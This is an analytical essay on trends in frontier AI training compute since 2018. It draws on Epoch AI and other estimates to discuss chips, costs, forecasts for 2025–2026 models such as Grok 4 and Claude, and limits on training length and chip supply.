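The same process occurred within OpenAI. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train in June 2018. OpenAI had already used 33 times as much to train a program that played the video game Dota 2. A later Dota system used 6.7 × 10²² FLOP in December 2019, five months before GPT-3. Sevilla and Roldán found that compute for OpenAI's top models of all kinds grew 5.3x a year from August 2017 to May 2024 (90% interval 2.5x to 10.2x). For the flagship GPT models alone, they estimated 10.9x a year, though from only five models and with an interval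 of 4.0x to 62.6x.

However, growth in the compute used for OpenAI's largest training run of any kind also seems to have slowed. That compute grew 9.3x a year from the first Dota system to GPT-3, then 4.5x a year over the equally long period from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This slowdown cannot be explained by language models catching up with game-playing systems. OpenAI may have been catching up with larger companies, or it may have run into limits on chips and money.

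Sevilla and Roldán suggest that similar limits slowed the frontier as a whole around 2018. They conjecture that from 2010 to 2018 there was a "compute overhang", meaning experiments were small compared with the hardware available. Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small but growing clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, so growth slowed. Sevilla and Roldán say they are not confident in this explanation.

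The current list gives it mixed support. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a hundred V100s for a month, which is a plausible limit for a shared cluster. The record did stall just below that level, rising only from 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016 to 8.7 × 10²¹ in May 2018. But Nvidia's Megatron models passed 10²² in September 2019, and eight months later GPT-3 used 14 times as much compute as the largest of them. If the need for dedicated clusters was the obstacle, OpenAI and its partners overcame it quickly.

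The two explanations are compatible. Spare hardware could explain why training compute at the frontier grew quickly before 2018, and catching up to the frontier could explain why compute for language models kept growing quickly for another two years.

### Chips, training time and budgets

After the break, growth had to come from faster chips, more chips or longer training. Epoch AI estimated that for frontier models since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third and chip speed for the rest.

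The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since many models lack a figure for at least one of the three. When it used only models with all three figures, it got 4.3x. Utilisation also rose about 1.1x a year, which may have added a little, but only 22 models had an estimate.

The earlier growth was unusually fast. With chip speed rising 1.41x a year, compute could grow 25x a year only if the number of chips multiplied by training time rose almost 18-fold a year. Since 2018, that product has risen about 2.6-fold a year. A field could sustain 18-fold growth for a few years by taking over existing machines, but not by buying new ones at the pace the industry has kept up since.

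Cost estimates support the same conclusion. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 frontier models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, chosen by the same top-ten rule. They counted the cost of each training run as the value its hardware lost during the run, plus electricity, assuming that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year. This cost rose 2.4x a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x). Estimates based on cloud rental prices rose 2.5x a year.

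Their figures for GPT-4 also show why existing hardware matters so much. The training run cost about $40 million, but buying the chips and servers would have cost about $800 million. Someone therefore has to put up far more money for a project that needs a new cluster than for one that fits on an existing cluster.

If training compute grew 4.2x a year and its cost grew 2.4x a year, the amount of compute a dollar could buy grew about 1.75x a year. At that rate, growing compute 25x a year would have required budgets to rise about 14x a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, budgets would reach almost $8 billion within two years.

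None of this proves what caused the break in 2020. Both studies cover frontier models of every kind and fit a single growth rate to data from before and after 2020, so they cannot show whether language-model developers ran out of spare chips that year. It is also unclear whether budgets limited the size of models or developers asked only for the money their plans required. A better test would compare chip numbers, training times and budgets for language models alone, before and after GPT-3.

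### Predicting later models

Sevilla and Roldán checked their growth rate by using it to "predict" the training compute of models that already existed. They started from GPT-3's compute, rounded to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 4x a year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, when Gemini Ultra did. At 5x a year, the figures would have been 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall between these predictions.

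The test is partly circular, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data that produced the growth rates. Sevilla and Roldán therefore repeated it with data from before June 2020. Up to then, training compute had grown 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, so a forecaster might have chosen any rate from 3x to 7x. Those rates give about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for December 2023. Gemini Ultra's compute falls within that range, but the test is weak because the range spans a factor of 20.

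The estimate for Gemini Ultra rules out the possibility that training compute for language models kept growing at its earlier rate of 25x a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest model of December 2023 would have taken almost 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 500 times the estimate. In 2020, the growth rate for AI as a whole would have given a far better forecast for language models, as the catch-up account implies.

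Models released after May 2024 are a fairer test because they could not have influenced the fitted rates. The table projects three growth rates forward from GPT-3 and then from Gemini Ultra, using estimates from Epoch AI's current list. All figures are in FLOP.

| Start | Model predicted | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | At 9x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
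| GPT-3 | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | Grok 3 (February 2025) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Gemini Ultra | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The training compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, language models from Elon Musk's company xAI, are close to what growth of 4x to 5x a year would give and well below what 9x would give. The record for training compute grew 4.3x a year from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4.

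The result depends on the date of the test, though, because records rise in steps. No model on the list exceeded Gemini Ultra for 14 months. In January 2025 the record was still 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a quarter of what growth of 4x a year would have produced. Grok 3 brought it back to the trend a month later. Both of the later successes also come from a single company. The next largest model on the list, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than expected from growth of 4x a year.

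### The largest models of 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. It also reports an increase of about 10,000-fold among the five largest models. At 5x a year, that increase would take 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to late 2025, so the rate may reflect few models from 2026.

If training compute for the largest model grew 4x to 5x a year after Gemini Ultra, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If that remains true in December, the record is 6 to 12 times below the trend and has grown only about 2.2x a year since Gemini Ultra.

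A larger run may have gone unreported, and the hardware for one exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 30% utilisation, it could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly three to five months.

But at least one leading company has been using much less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is at least 30 times less than the trend predicts for the largest model at the end of the year. Kaplan, like his colleague McCandlish, thinks public estimates for Claude models are typically too high.

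Epoch AI's entry for Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, shows how such an error could arise. Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reasoning that it was larger than an earlier Claude model and might be similar in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It marked the estimate as speculative. If analysts assume that a secretive company's new model is about as large as its competitors' models, their estimates will tend to confirm the existing trend. Kaplan's figure concerns later models, so it does not show that the Opus 4 estimate is wrong.

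Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argued that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He considered 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable and guessed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. Both numbers are speculation by an outsider. Even if they are right, neither model would restore the trend. A model of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2027 would mean growth of about 3x a year since Gemini Ultra.

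Companies may also have less reason to keep enlarging their training runs. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his example of three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7. The models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, can produce much of such a gain.

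OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-5 in 2025, using less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5. The news site Transformer noted that each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before; the same increase would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Limits on further growth

Longer training runs have contributed to the growth in compute, but runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI found that training time for the five largest language models at the time had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. It also estimated that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would get a better model by starting later with better chips and algorithms.

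A simple calculation gives almost the same limit. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and starts training *T* years before it, using the chips and algorithms available at the start. If the two together improve by a factor *g* each year, the value of the run is proportional to

*T* × *g*^(−*T*)

The first term rises as the run gets longer, and the second falls because a longer run uses older technology. Their product is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year, so *g* is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

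On current trends, training runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could offset the slowdown by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centres.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than 5x a year. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Luke Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity in use has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, which is faster than the recent growth in sales. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in total capacity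 will eventually slow to that rate.

These figures do not limit how fast the largest training run can grow, because it uses only part of the world's chips and can take a larger share. As long as training time grows 1.4x a year, a run can grow 5x a year with 3.6x as much hardware, which is not far above Emberson's 3.3x. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is also about 3.3x a year. But if training time stopped growing and total capacity grew only 2.5x a year, a run would need to double its share of the world's chips every year to stay on trend. A run using 5% of them would need 40% three years later.

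OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they still have some room to increase their share. Once that share is much larger, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on how fast manufacturers produce chips. Hutcheson (2026), who studied Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks money is less likely to be the immediate obstacle.

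A company can also increase its total compute quickly without training a much larger model, since it needs chips for experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4x a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending.
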